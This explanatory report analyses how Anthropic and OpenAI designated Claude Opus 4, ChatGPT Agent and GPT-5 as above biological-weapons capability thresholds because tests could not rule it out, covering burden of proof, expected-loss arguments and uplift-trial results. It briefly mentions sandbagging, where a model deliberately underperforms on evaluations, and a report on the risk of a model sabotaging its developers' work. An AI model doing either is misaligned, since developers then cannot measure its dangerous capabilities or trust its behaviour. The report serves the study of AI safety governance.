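# Precautionary "Cannot Rule Out" Designations in AI Safety Frameworks

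## Capability thresholds and the three designations of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that it had reserved for models able to help people make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model states that the company had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold at which its policy requires those safeguards. Anthropic applied them because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

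A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as over a danger threshold without having established that it is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, lists the practice among the main developments of the year. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

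### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that most such risk management was still voluntary. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Claude Opus 4 came out. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and the second version dates from 15 April 2025.

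Both companies define in advance a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and promise to protect a model more strongly if it reaches that level. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the threshold determines when protections must increase, and a separate list of required safeguards determines by how much. Anthropic defends this arrangement as proportional because it applies the strongest protections to the models that pose the most risk, without burdening weaker models.

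The developer first tests the model on problems in virology or laboratory troubleshooting and asks outside experts to probe it. The developer may also run trials in which people attempt part of a dangerous task with the model's help. Much of this work uses a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, and a determined attacker might get past the refusals or steal the model. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's full ability.

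Staff then compare the results with the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Outsiders may advise, but each company makes the final decision about its own model.

If a company finds that a model has reached a threshold, it applies the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic moves from its baseline, the ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) Standard, to the ASL-3 Standard, which covers both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI has two levels, summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical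 capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and must also have safeguards during development. All three designations of 2025 concerned the lower of the levels that each company was guarding against, ASL-3 at Anthropic and High at OpenAI.

### The two biology thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main table of the RSP defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons", and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. An appendix instead says "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Because the appendix uses "or" rather than "and", a model that helped only with production would, on paper, meet its definition but might not meet the table's.

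OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High biological and chemical capability as the ability to provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Counterfactual assistance is help that people would not otherwise have had. The definition covers only known threats, and helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen falls under the Critical threshold.

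Both definitions depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than with other available tools. A chatbot that repeats what any search engine would return gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming. OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Anthropic imagines attackers who have funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start.

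The comparison with "other available tools" needs a baseline year. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023. Because chatbots were weaker or nonexistent then, a new model may cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what last year's chatbots could do. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it wants to know how much risk the current generations of models are creating, which a baseline that moved forward every year would hide.

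Deciding whether a model has crossed either threshold takes a good deal of judgement, because neither threshold is a number and no test measures either directly. Anthropic says in the RSP that its comparison with 2023 is "hard to make in practice" and that it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would lead it to act. Developers cannot reasonably ask novices to build a weapon, so they rely on written plans, harmless stand-in tasks and expert opinion. Anthropic acknowledges that it is not sure how uplift in such a study translates into uplift in the real world.

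### Ruled out, confirmed, or neither

Tests of this kind can end in three ways. The developer may rule out the capability, which means showing with enough evidence that the model is below the threshold. It may confirm that the model is above the threshold, or it may be unable to do either.

In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had improved too little to need the ASL-3 Standard, so Anthropic ruled the threshold out and kept the model on ASL-2. For Opus 4, Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 but could not rule out ASL-3. One of its tests, a set of long virology tasks, included a range for inconclusive results. A score under 50% counted towards ruling the capability out, a score over 80% counted towards confirming it, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed.

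Better tests may shrink that middle zone, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on the new safeguards, says that a model's status takes longer to establish the closer the model is to a threshold. A weak model fails the tests by a wide margin, but a model near the threshold passes some and fails others, and a failure may reflect poor elicitation instead of missing ability. OpenAI says in the Preparedness Framework that it regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score alone does not rule out a capability.

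An if-then rule has no obvious place for an inconclusive result. "If the model has reached the threshold, apply the safeguards" covers a model that has reached it and, by implication, one that has not. The RSP's summary of release conditions has the same two cases. Anthropic may deploy a model if its capabilities are sufficiently far from the threshold, or if they have surpassed it and the ASL-3 safeguards are in place. Read literally, these conditions do not cover a model whose status is undetermined. Both frameworks have further provisions for inconclusive tests, and under Anthropic's, the company must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Whether the model has actually crossed it remains open, and the wording of the 2025 designations reflects that uncertainty.

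### The designations of May, July and August 2025

Anthropic ruled out CBRN-3 for its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but noticed some improvement on stand-in tasks for biological weapons work and expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic says that after launching Sonnet 3.7 it decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required and to get practice running them.

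The next model, Claude Opus 4, had clearly better test results than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and some outside testers reported that it behaved unlike any model they had examined before. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and described the release under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It was provisional in that Anthropic's announcement kept open the option of removing or adjusting the protections if the company later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

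In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework stated that even the company's most advanced models without safeguards "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas such as biology. But by June, the company wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the High capability threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of some successors to o3, its reasoning model at the time.

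ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, followed on 17 July. OpenAI said it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It called the decision a "precautionary approach" because it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card explains that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that although each recent gain looked minor by itself, OpenAI believed enough of them could carry a model across the threshold. Without such reasoning, a developer could keep clearing models for years because each was only slightly better than one it had already cleared.

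Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision more bluntly. He granted that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*).

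The third designation came on 7 August and covered gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model in GPT-5. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the July wording almost exactly, citing a lack of "definitive evidence" and a "precautionary approach". Later in the card, OpenAI gives a different explanation, writing that the model "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability" and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates.

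"Cannot rule out" describes the Claude Opus 4 designation exactly, the ChatGPT Agent designation fairly well, and the GPT-5 designation only loosely. The phrase fits exactly when a developer says it has shown neither that a model is over the threshold nor that it is under it. Anthropic said both about Claude Opus 4. OpenAI explicitly said only that it lacked definitive evidence that its models were dangerous, which could also be true of models well below the threshold. For ChatGPT Agent, the argument from accumulation gives a reason to think the model might already have crossed. There is very little comparable support for GPT-5. A model that remains on the cusp has, on a plain reading, not crossed, and OpenAI would have reason to prepare the organisation for later versions even if it had no doubt about the present one. Readiness also influenced Anthropic, which chose the safeguards before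 it had the results.

### What the designations leave in dispute

A crossing claim alleges that a model passed a capability threshold without the safeguards its developer's framework requires at that threshold. Anyone making the claim needs evidence about both the model's capabilities and its safeguards.

The question of pre-emption is whether a precautionary designation really is an answer given in advance, as it appears to be. People raised it almost at once. In a comment on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader was unsure how a model that "reached ASL-3" differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically not broken anything if the model was only being treated that way.

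One worry is that precautionary designations dilute the thresholds. If doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards, a reader who sees "High" on a system card can no longer infer that the model has the dangerous ability. Some will infer it anyway. Nolan told Fortune's readers that the classification means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and a few paragraphs later reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. It is unclear whether crossing a threshold still means what the definition says or now means that the company is nervous.

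The company that makes the designation also decides whether its safeguards meet the standard, and a designation is worth little if they do not. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, which reviewed the July system card, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to have the High-level security controls in place. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved such a claim.

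## Who must prove what when the tests are inconclusive

Courts deal with incomplete evidence by giving one side the burden of proof. If a prosecutor cannot prove guilt, the defendant goes free, even if nobody has proved innocence. A safety framework needs a similar rule. A company can promise stronger safeguards once someone shows that a model is over a threshold, or it can promise them unless someone shows that the model is below it. These promises lead to different safeguards only when the tests are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4.

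Anthropic promises to apply the safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. It adopted this rule in October 2024, in version 2.0 of the RSP, which replaced tests fixed in advance with an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic made the change because predefined tests might miss new risks or be too conservative. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such rule for High capability, although OpenAI has acted much as if it did.

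### What Anthropic has to show

Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. A model qualifies if its effective compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better algorithms, has grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. Otherwise, the model needs no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asks for it.

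Otherwise, Anthropic carries out a comprehensive assessment to try to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even with any improvements a moderately resourced group could make. It allows for these improvements because a customer might fine-tune the model, or a thief might modify a stolen copy, in the months after the tests.

The RSP divides this showing into four parts, starting with threat models. Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has mapped the most likely and most damaging routes to harm, including who would attack, how they would do it and where they would need the model's help. It must also argue that it has not left out any route with substantial risk.

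The evaluations must then give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Anthropic has to explain the model's scores and check that a low score reflects weak ability rather than a badly designed test. A score of 65% on the virology tasks, in the middle of the inconclusive range, would not have proved Claude Opus 4 dangerous, but Anthropic could not have used it as strong evidence of safety.

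For elicitation, Anthropic must show that its researchers cannot get sufficiently useful help from the model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. At a minimum, it fine-tunes the test version of the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

The last part is forecasting, in which Anthropic estimates how likely more training and better elicitation are to raise the scores before the next full round of tests. It admits in a footnote that these estimates are informal, and it does not state how bad a forecast would have to be to defeat the case for the lower standard.

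Staff put all this into a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has "sufficiently established" that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If they decide to release the model, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The RSP does not require either to consent to the release.

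In law, the burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence has to be. Anthropic has clearly assigned the burden but left the standard vague. "Compelling", "strong" and "sufficiently" are all open to interpretation, and two executives decide how much evidence they require. According to the changelog, Anthropic used to set a more precise standard, a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. It dropped this requirement in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to support an exact figure.

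### The default, and the footnote that foresaw its use

If the two executives find that Anthropic cannot make the showing, the company "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must then apply the ASL-3 Standard and assess the model again, this time to confirm that it does not need ASL-4.

In the follow-up assessment, Anthropic bore the same burden one level higher. It had to show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough from CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping state weapons programmes, and it concluded that the model was. An inconclusive result would have been much harder to handle, because Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards and so could not apply them as a precaution. The default works well only when the next safeguards are ready, which helps explain why Anthropic started preparing the ASL-3 Standard before it had Claude Opus 4's results.

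In footnote 9 of the RSP, Anthropic wrote that it might need the default for "a substantial period" in which models were "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. Anthropic probably wrote this without having seen Claude Opus 4's results, since the changelog entry for May 2025 concerns only an unrelated point about security. The footnote also covers weaker cases than Claude Opus 4, which had clearly improved on the tests. Under this rule, Anthropic could put a model on ASL-3 with almost no evidence that it was dangerous, because it no longer had enough evidence that the model was safe.

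But the default applies only if the executives accept that the showing has failed. When Anthropic assessed a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, against a different threshold in the RSP, it wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. It did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work. Two models that raise similar doubts can therefore be classified differently, depending on whether the executives think the case for safety is good enough.

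### Did Anthropic have a choice?

Anthropic described the Claude Opus 4 decision first as an obligation and then as more than it had to do, and the two descriptions do not fit together easily. In the background section of its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it must apply a higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, "or if we have not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. A few paragraphs later, it called the decision proactive and wrote that the RSP "allows us to err on the side of caution".

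Timing explains part of the conflict. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next leading model more strongly. The policy did not require this at the time, because the model had not finished testing and might have turned out to be well below the threshold. By the day of release, Anthropic had the results and still could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. To release Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-2 Standard, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have had to find that the model was sufficiently far below CBRN-3, which the company was publicly saying it could not establish.

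Anthropic's description of the step as voluntary has some support. The default applies when Anthropic determines that it cannot make the showing, and in May it had not yet determined this. Its report on the safeguards said that it was "still evaluating" whether the model needed ASL-3 or whether the old protections were enough. Footnote 9 also supports the description, because Anthropic writes there that it would "choose to implement" the safeguards, although the sentence the footnote is attached to gives it no choice.

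Anthropic was not entitled to apply the lower standard just because its assessment was unfinished. The glossary of the RSP defines the ASL-3 Standard as the safeguards required when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", and nobody had certified Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could have held the model back until it finished testing, but once it chose to release the model that day, its policy required the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic used the language of obligation when it rewrote the RSP in 2026, saying that it had developed stronger safeguards "in order to comply with" the ASL-3 deployment standard.

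The answer mainly affects whether Anthropic could later drop the safeguards. If they were voluntary, it could remove them whenever they became expensive or annoyed customers, without breaking the RSP. If the policy required them, Anthropic would first have to make the full four-part showing that it could not make in May.

The announcement lets Anthropic remove the ASL-3 measures if it concludes that Claude Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. This is stricter than letting Anthropic drop them at will, but easier to meet than the RSP's test, because a model just under the threshold has not surpassed it but is hardly "sufficiently far" below it. The RSP is not entirely consistent on this point. For a model "just barely below" the threshold, another footnote suggests only that the Responsible Scaling Officer might limit further training until the ASL-3 measures are in place. Still, anyone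 checking a future withdrawal should ask for the evidence that the four-part showing requires, not just a statement that the model was below the threshold.

The consequences of a failure also depend on the answer. When a model requires ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place immediately, the RSP requires interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If those are not possible, Anthropic must withdraw the model from use and replace it with a weaker one or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. It must also stop training models of similar or greater ability until the security standard is in place. A gap in safeguards that Anthropic had adopted purely as an extra would trigger none of these obligations, and it would be hard to call the gap a breach rather than poor practice.

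Anthropic has kept the power to settle such questions itself. Under footnote 16 of the RSP, the company follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. The same two people decide whether a model has passed. Outsiders can compare the decision with the published text, but the policy gives them no way to overrule it.

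### OpenAI's missing default

OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model covered by its Preparedness Framework. For each evaluation, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. It can follow up with "deep dives", such as expert probing, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations. The SAG, OpenAI's internal advisory group, receives the results in a Capabilities Report and weighs all the available evidence, taking into account how far it trusts the tests.

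Section 3.3 of OpenAI's framework lists three things the SAG may do next. It may determine that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards. It may conclude that the model has not crossed it, if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds. Or it may ask for a deep dive. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as if they had crossed the capability threshold, which is not one of the listed options.

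OpenAI's framework allowed this but did not require it. The framework introduces the list with the words "These can include", so other outcomes are possible. If a model passes the indicative thresholds and the deep dive then produces mixed results, Anthropic's policy would put the model on the higher standard. OpenAI's SAG could ask for another deep dive, declare the threshold crossed, or recommend a precautionary designation, and the framework does not specify which it should do or what happens to the release in the meantime.

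Section 4 partly fills the gap. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will "start to work on safeguards" even without a formal determination, but this does not oblige it to finish them before release. The ban on releasing a model without adequate safeguards covers models that "reach High capability". As written, OpenAI could release a model that probably had High capability with unfinished safeguards, as long as nobody had made the determination. In July 2025, OpenAI did more than its rule required and activated the safeguards at launch.

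OpenAI's rule for Critical capability is stricter and requires additional safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach that level, whether or not it plans to release them. A forecast is a stronger claim than a failure to rule something out, but OpenAI has since acted on the weaker one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had concluded the model did meet the threshold.

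Appendix B of the framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who may accept any remaining risk, appoints the SAG's members and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. These rules give OpenAI's leadership as much power to decline to make a precautionary designation as to make one.

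The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes this arrangement. It tells readers to expect OpenAI to do "whatever leadership wants" and expresses doubt that the SAG or the board would object successfully. The 2025 designations do not test that prediction, because the leadership chose the cautious course. A case in which the SAG wanted safeguards and the leadership wanted to ship without them would test it.

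The post's more technical complaint is that OpenAI treats elicitation as giving only a lower bound, when "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities", because a company that wants to clear a model needs to know the most that the model might be able to do. The post proposes a safety buffer, a cautious allowance for what better elicitation would add to the score. If, hypothetically, a model scored 60 and the danger level were 70, a buffer of 15 would prevent the company from clearing it. The framework has no general buffer of this kind. The closest it comes is for sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One possible response in that case is to use "a conservative upper bound" on the results.

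The post also points out that OpenAI's definition of High biological capability doesn't specify whether such a model would enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. This makes it harder to prove either that a model is over the threshold or that it isn't, because testers who agreed completely about what the model could do might still disagree about whether it qualified.

OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its rules. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that by December the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, comes closest to stating a general principle. It says that OpenAI incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.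 For example, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

In this example, OpenAI reports what it has done "out of an abundance of caution" but does not promise to do it again. A company could release its next uncertain model without safeguards and still say it had applied a margin it considered appropriate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company will also revise the Preparedness Framework, which gives it an opportunity to make the practice a commitment. Google DeepMind instead sets an early-warning alert level below the dangerous capability itself.

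### Why act before the answer is in?

Boaz Barak's defence of the ChatGPT Agent designation, that OpenAI could not be sure of the danger but would have been irresponsible to ignore it, is an argument about expected loss. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and what the precaution costs. Safeguards are worth applying when

p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, L is the expected loss if it is over and the company adds no safeguards, r is the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and C is the burden the safeguards impose, including engineers' time. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, so part of the burden falls on honest biologists.

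OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In an invented example, suppose that an attack would do $200 billion of damage, and that a model over the threshold, without extra safeguards, has a 10% chance of leading to such an attack within a year. L is then $20 billion. If the model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold, and the safeguards prevent half of the loss and cost $200 million a year, their expected benefit is 0.1 × $20 billion × 0.5, or $1 billion, which is five times their cost.

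The safeguards cost $200 million and would save $10 billion if the model were certainly over the threshold, so they pay for themselves once p exceeds 2%. A company that waited until it was 95% sure would leave them off whenever p was between 2% and 95%, a range that would include almost every inconclusive result.

Applying the safeguards can be worthwhile even if test results are only a few months away. Suppose that three more months of testing would settle the matter, and that costs and losses are spread evenly over the year. Applying the safeguards during those months costs $50 million and prevents an expected loss of $250 million. If the tests then clear the model, the company switches the safeguards off and has wasted $50 million. If L were only $2 billion, the safeguards would prevent just $25 million of expected loss over the same three months, and it would be better to wait for the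 results.

The even spread makes waiting look better than it is in one respect, because some losses cannot be undone when the results arrive. If a thief copies the weights in the second month, stronger security in the fourth will not undo the theft. The company could also delay the release until the tests are finished. That would remove the risk posed by customers but not the risk of theft, and the company would lose three months of sales and its users three months of benefits.

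The argument depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented 5% of the loss instead of half, the expected benefit would fall to $100 million and they would no longer be worth their cost. To defend a precautionary designation, a company therefore has to show both that the possible catastrophe is large and that its response would make a real difference.

Nobody knows the true values of p and L, and neither framework sets a figure for p at which safeguards should begin. This is the main practical argument for a burden-of-proof rule like Anthropic's, which staff can apply without agreeing on a probability. A company eager to release a model will also find it easier to persuade itself that a 10% risk is only 1% than to produce a four-part case it does not have.

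The rule can still lead to too few safeguards or too many. Anthropic only has to show that a model is unlikely to be over the threshold, and many people would call a 5% chance unlikely, although safeguards in the example above were worth having at anything over 2%. If L were $2 billion, the break-even point would rise to 20%, and a strict demand for proof would impose safeguards on many models for which they cost more than they saved. That expense would be hardest to justify during the long period Anthropic foresaw in footnote 9, when models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but Anthropic cannot clear them.

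## What the tests showed for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

Nobody could calculate the chance that one of these models was over the threshold, so the companies judged it, mainly from biology tests. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For chemical risks, Anthropic ran no tests of its own on Claude Opus 4 and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assesses Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results. OpenAI applies its biology results to chemical weapons too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

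Anthropic designed most of its tests to rule out a capability. If a model does badly enough on such a test, Anthropic can conclude that the model is below the threshold. A good score proves much less, because a model can pass a fairly easy test and still be of little use to an attacker. Tests that could show a model is over the threshold are harder to run, since they usually need human participants.

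### The weapons-planning trial

Anthropic came closest to measuring uplift with a controlled trial in which people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

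The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the assisted score by the control score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Based on its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the level of significant additional risk at an uplift of 5 or more, and it regarded anything up to 2.8 as acceptable.

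Claude Opus 4 was therefore within Anthropic's limit, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. A narrow pass was not enough because the RSP required Anthropic to show that the model was well below the threshold.

Opus 4 passed very narrowly. With a control score of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to an assisted score of 70%, only 7 points above the Opus 4 group's average, and Anthropic gives both averages a range of plus or minus 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the threshold. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

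Every participant's plan still contained critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reports that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these mistakes than the control group. The post contrasts this with a 2023 experiment of similar design, which found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a chatbot and plans written with the internet alone.

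The threshold of 5 is harder to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had not explained where either figure came from, and that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, which Anthropic does not specify, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. A ratio of 5 would have required a control score of 20% or less.

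Anthropic gave a second version of the upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it may mean

(assisted score − control score) / assisted score

On that reading, a threshold of 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5, and Claude Opus 4 scored about 0.6. The second version would then have the same problem as the first.

### Claude Opus 4's other results

Anthropic set a threshold for each of its other main tests at this level. The table compares Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared at the same time.

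| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more worrying | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
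| General laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four parts | Reached on three | Close on three |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | Full success for at least one pathogen | None | None |

In the long virology tasks, a model works through a multi-step process with software tools and is scored on the best of five attempts. Claude Opus 4 passed the 80% mark on one of the two tasks. Taken literally, that result counted towards confirming that the model was over the threshold, but Anthropic wrote only that the two scores had increased its concern. Claude Sonnet 4 scored in the inconclusive range on both tasks, and Anthropic cleared it anyway. Anthropic evidently used the marks as guides and based its decisions on the evidence as a whole.

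Many of the other tests did not distinguish between the two models. Both outscored the virology experts, and they tied on the weapons knowledge questions, far below the threshold. Anthropic considers the weapons knowledge test unreliable because its scores depend on human graders.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models about weapons development. They then reported, without a set pass mark, on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Claude Sonnet 4 showed some improvement, but too little to increase harm. These findings were consistent with the results of the planning trial and the virology tasks, and together they are better support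 for treating the models differently than any one score.

### The comparison with Claude Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic justified the designation mainly by citing Claude Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" over Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 3.7 only a few months before, so a large improvement would be a good reason not to clear the next model in the same way.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 went through a similar planning trial, with 12 hours of work over two days. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, outside participants scored 24% without it and 50% with it. Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%, and one of them reached 91% with it. In both groups, the score with the model was about 2.1 times the score without it. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that scores under 50% would suggest several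 key steps were wrong.

Deloitte later revised its rubric, which lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's ratio from 2.1 to 1.53. Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is about a fifth higher than the original figure and about two thirds higher than the revised one. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the updated grading for both models. But the revision changed Sonnet 3.7's ratio by almost 0.6, about twice the gap between Claude Opus 4's ratio and the 2.8 line.

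The other comparisons were mixed. Deloitte's specialists had concluded that Sonnet 3.7 did not warrant ASL-3 protections, and they were more worried about Opus 4. Opus 4 did only slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 on the virology troubleshooting questions and slightly worse on the weapons knowledge questions, where it gave 17 answers that were better than the experts' and Sonnet 3.7 gave 18. Anthropic had originally reported 17 for Sonnet 3.7 too.

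Sonnet 3.7's results had not been clearly reassuring either. It scored 69.7% on a long virology task, and Anthropic wrote that this score could neither rule ASL-3 in nor rule it out. Anthropic still found the model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, largely because no participant in the planning trial had produced a convincing plan without critical failures. No participant did so with Claude Opus 4 either. The best explanation for the different decisions is that Opus 4 had improved on the tests Anthropic trusted most, and that Anthropic had already seen a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

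### What pointed up for ChatGPT Agent, and what did not

OpenAI's threshold is about helping novices, but none of the biology evaluations in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compared novices working with and without the model. OpenAI relied instead on question sets, outside testers and expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

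The question sets showed little progress. In one, OpenAI gave the model 108 published laboratory protocols, each with an error added, and asked how to fix them. ChatGPT Agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3, above that median, but lowered the figure after doing more to stop the model from finding the answers online.

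Another set of questions tested tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work or knowing others who do. ChatGPT Agent and every other model OpenAI tested scored between 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and 80%, the score experts reached by consensus, so this result did not distinguish the new model from earlier ones. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images, ChatGPT Agent did no better than its predecessors. All of them beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, a much weaker model.

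External testers found the clearest improvement. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the model roughly equal to o3 on most tasks, but better where it could search for and combine several sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 over ten runs.

A model with o3's 15% success rate would get four or more of the ten questions right about one time in 20, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. On the full test, which SecureBio ran the following month, o3 scored 44%. The results on the ten questions are good evidence that ChatGPT Agent was better than o3 at finding obscure publications, but much weaker evidence that it could guide a beginner through an experiment.

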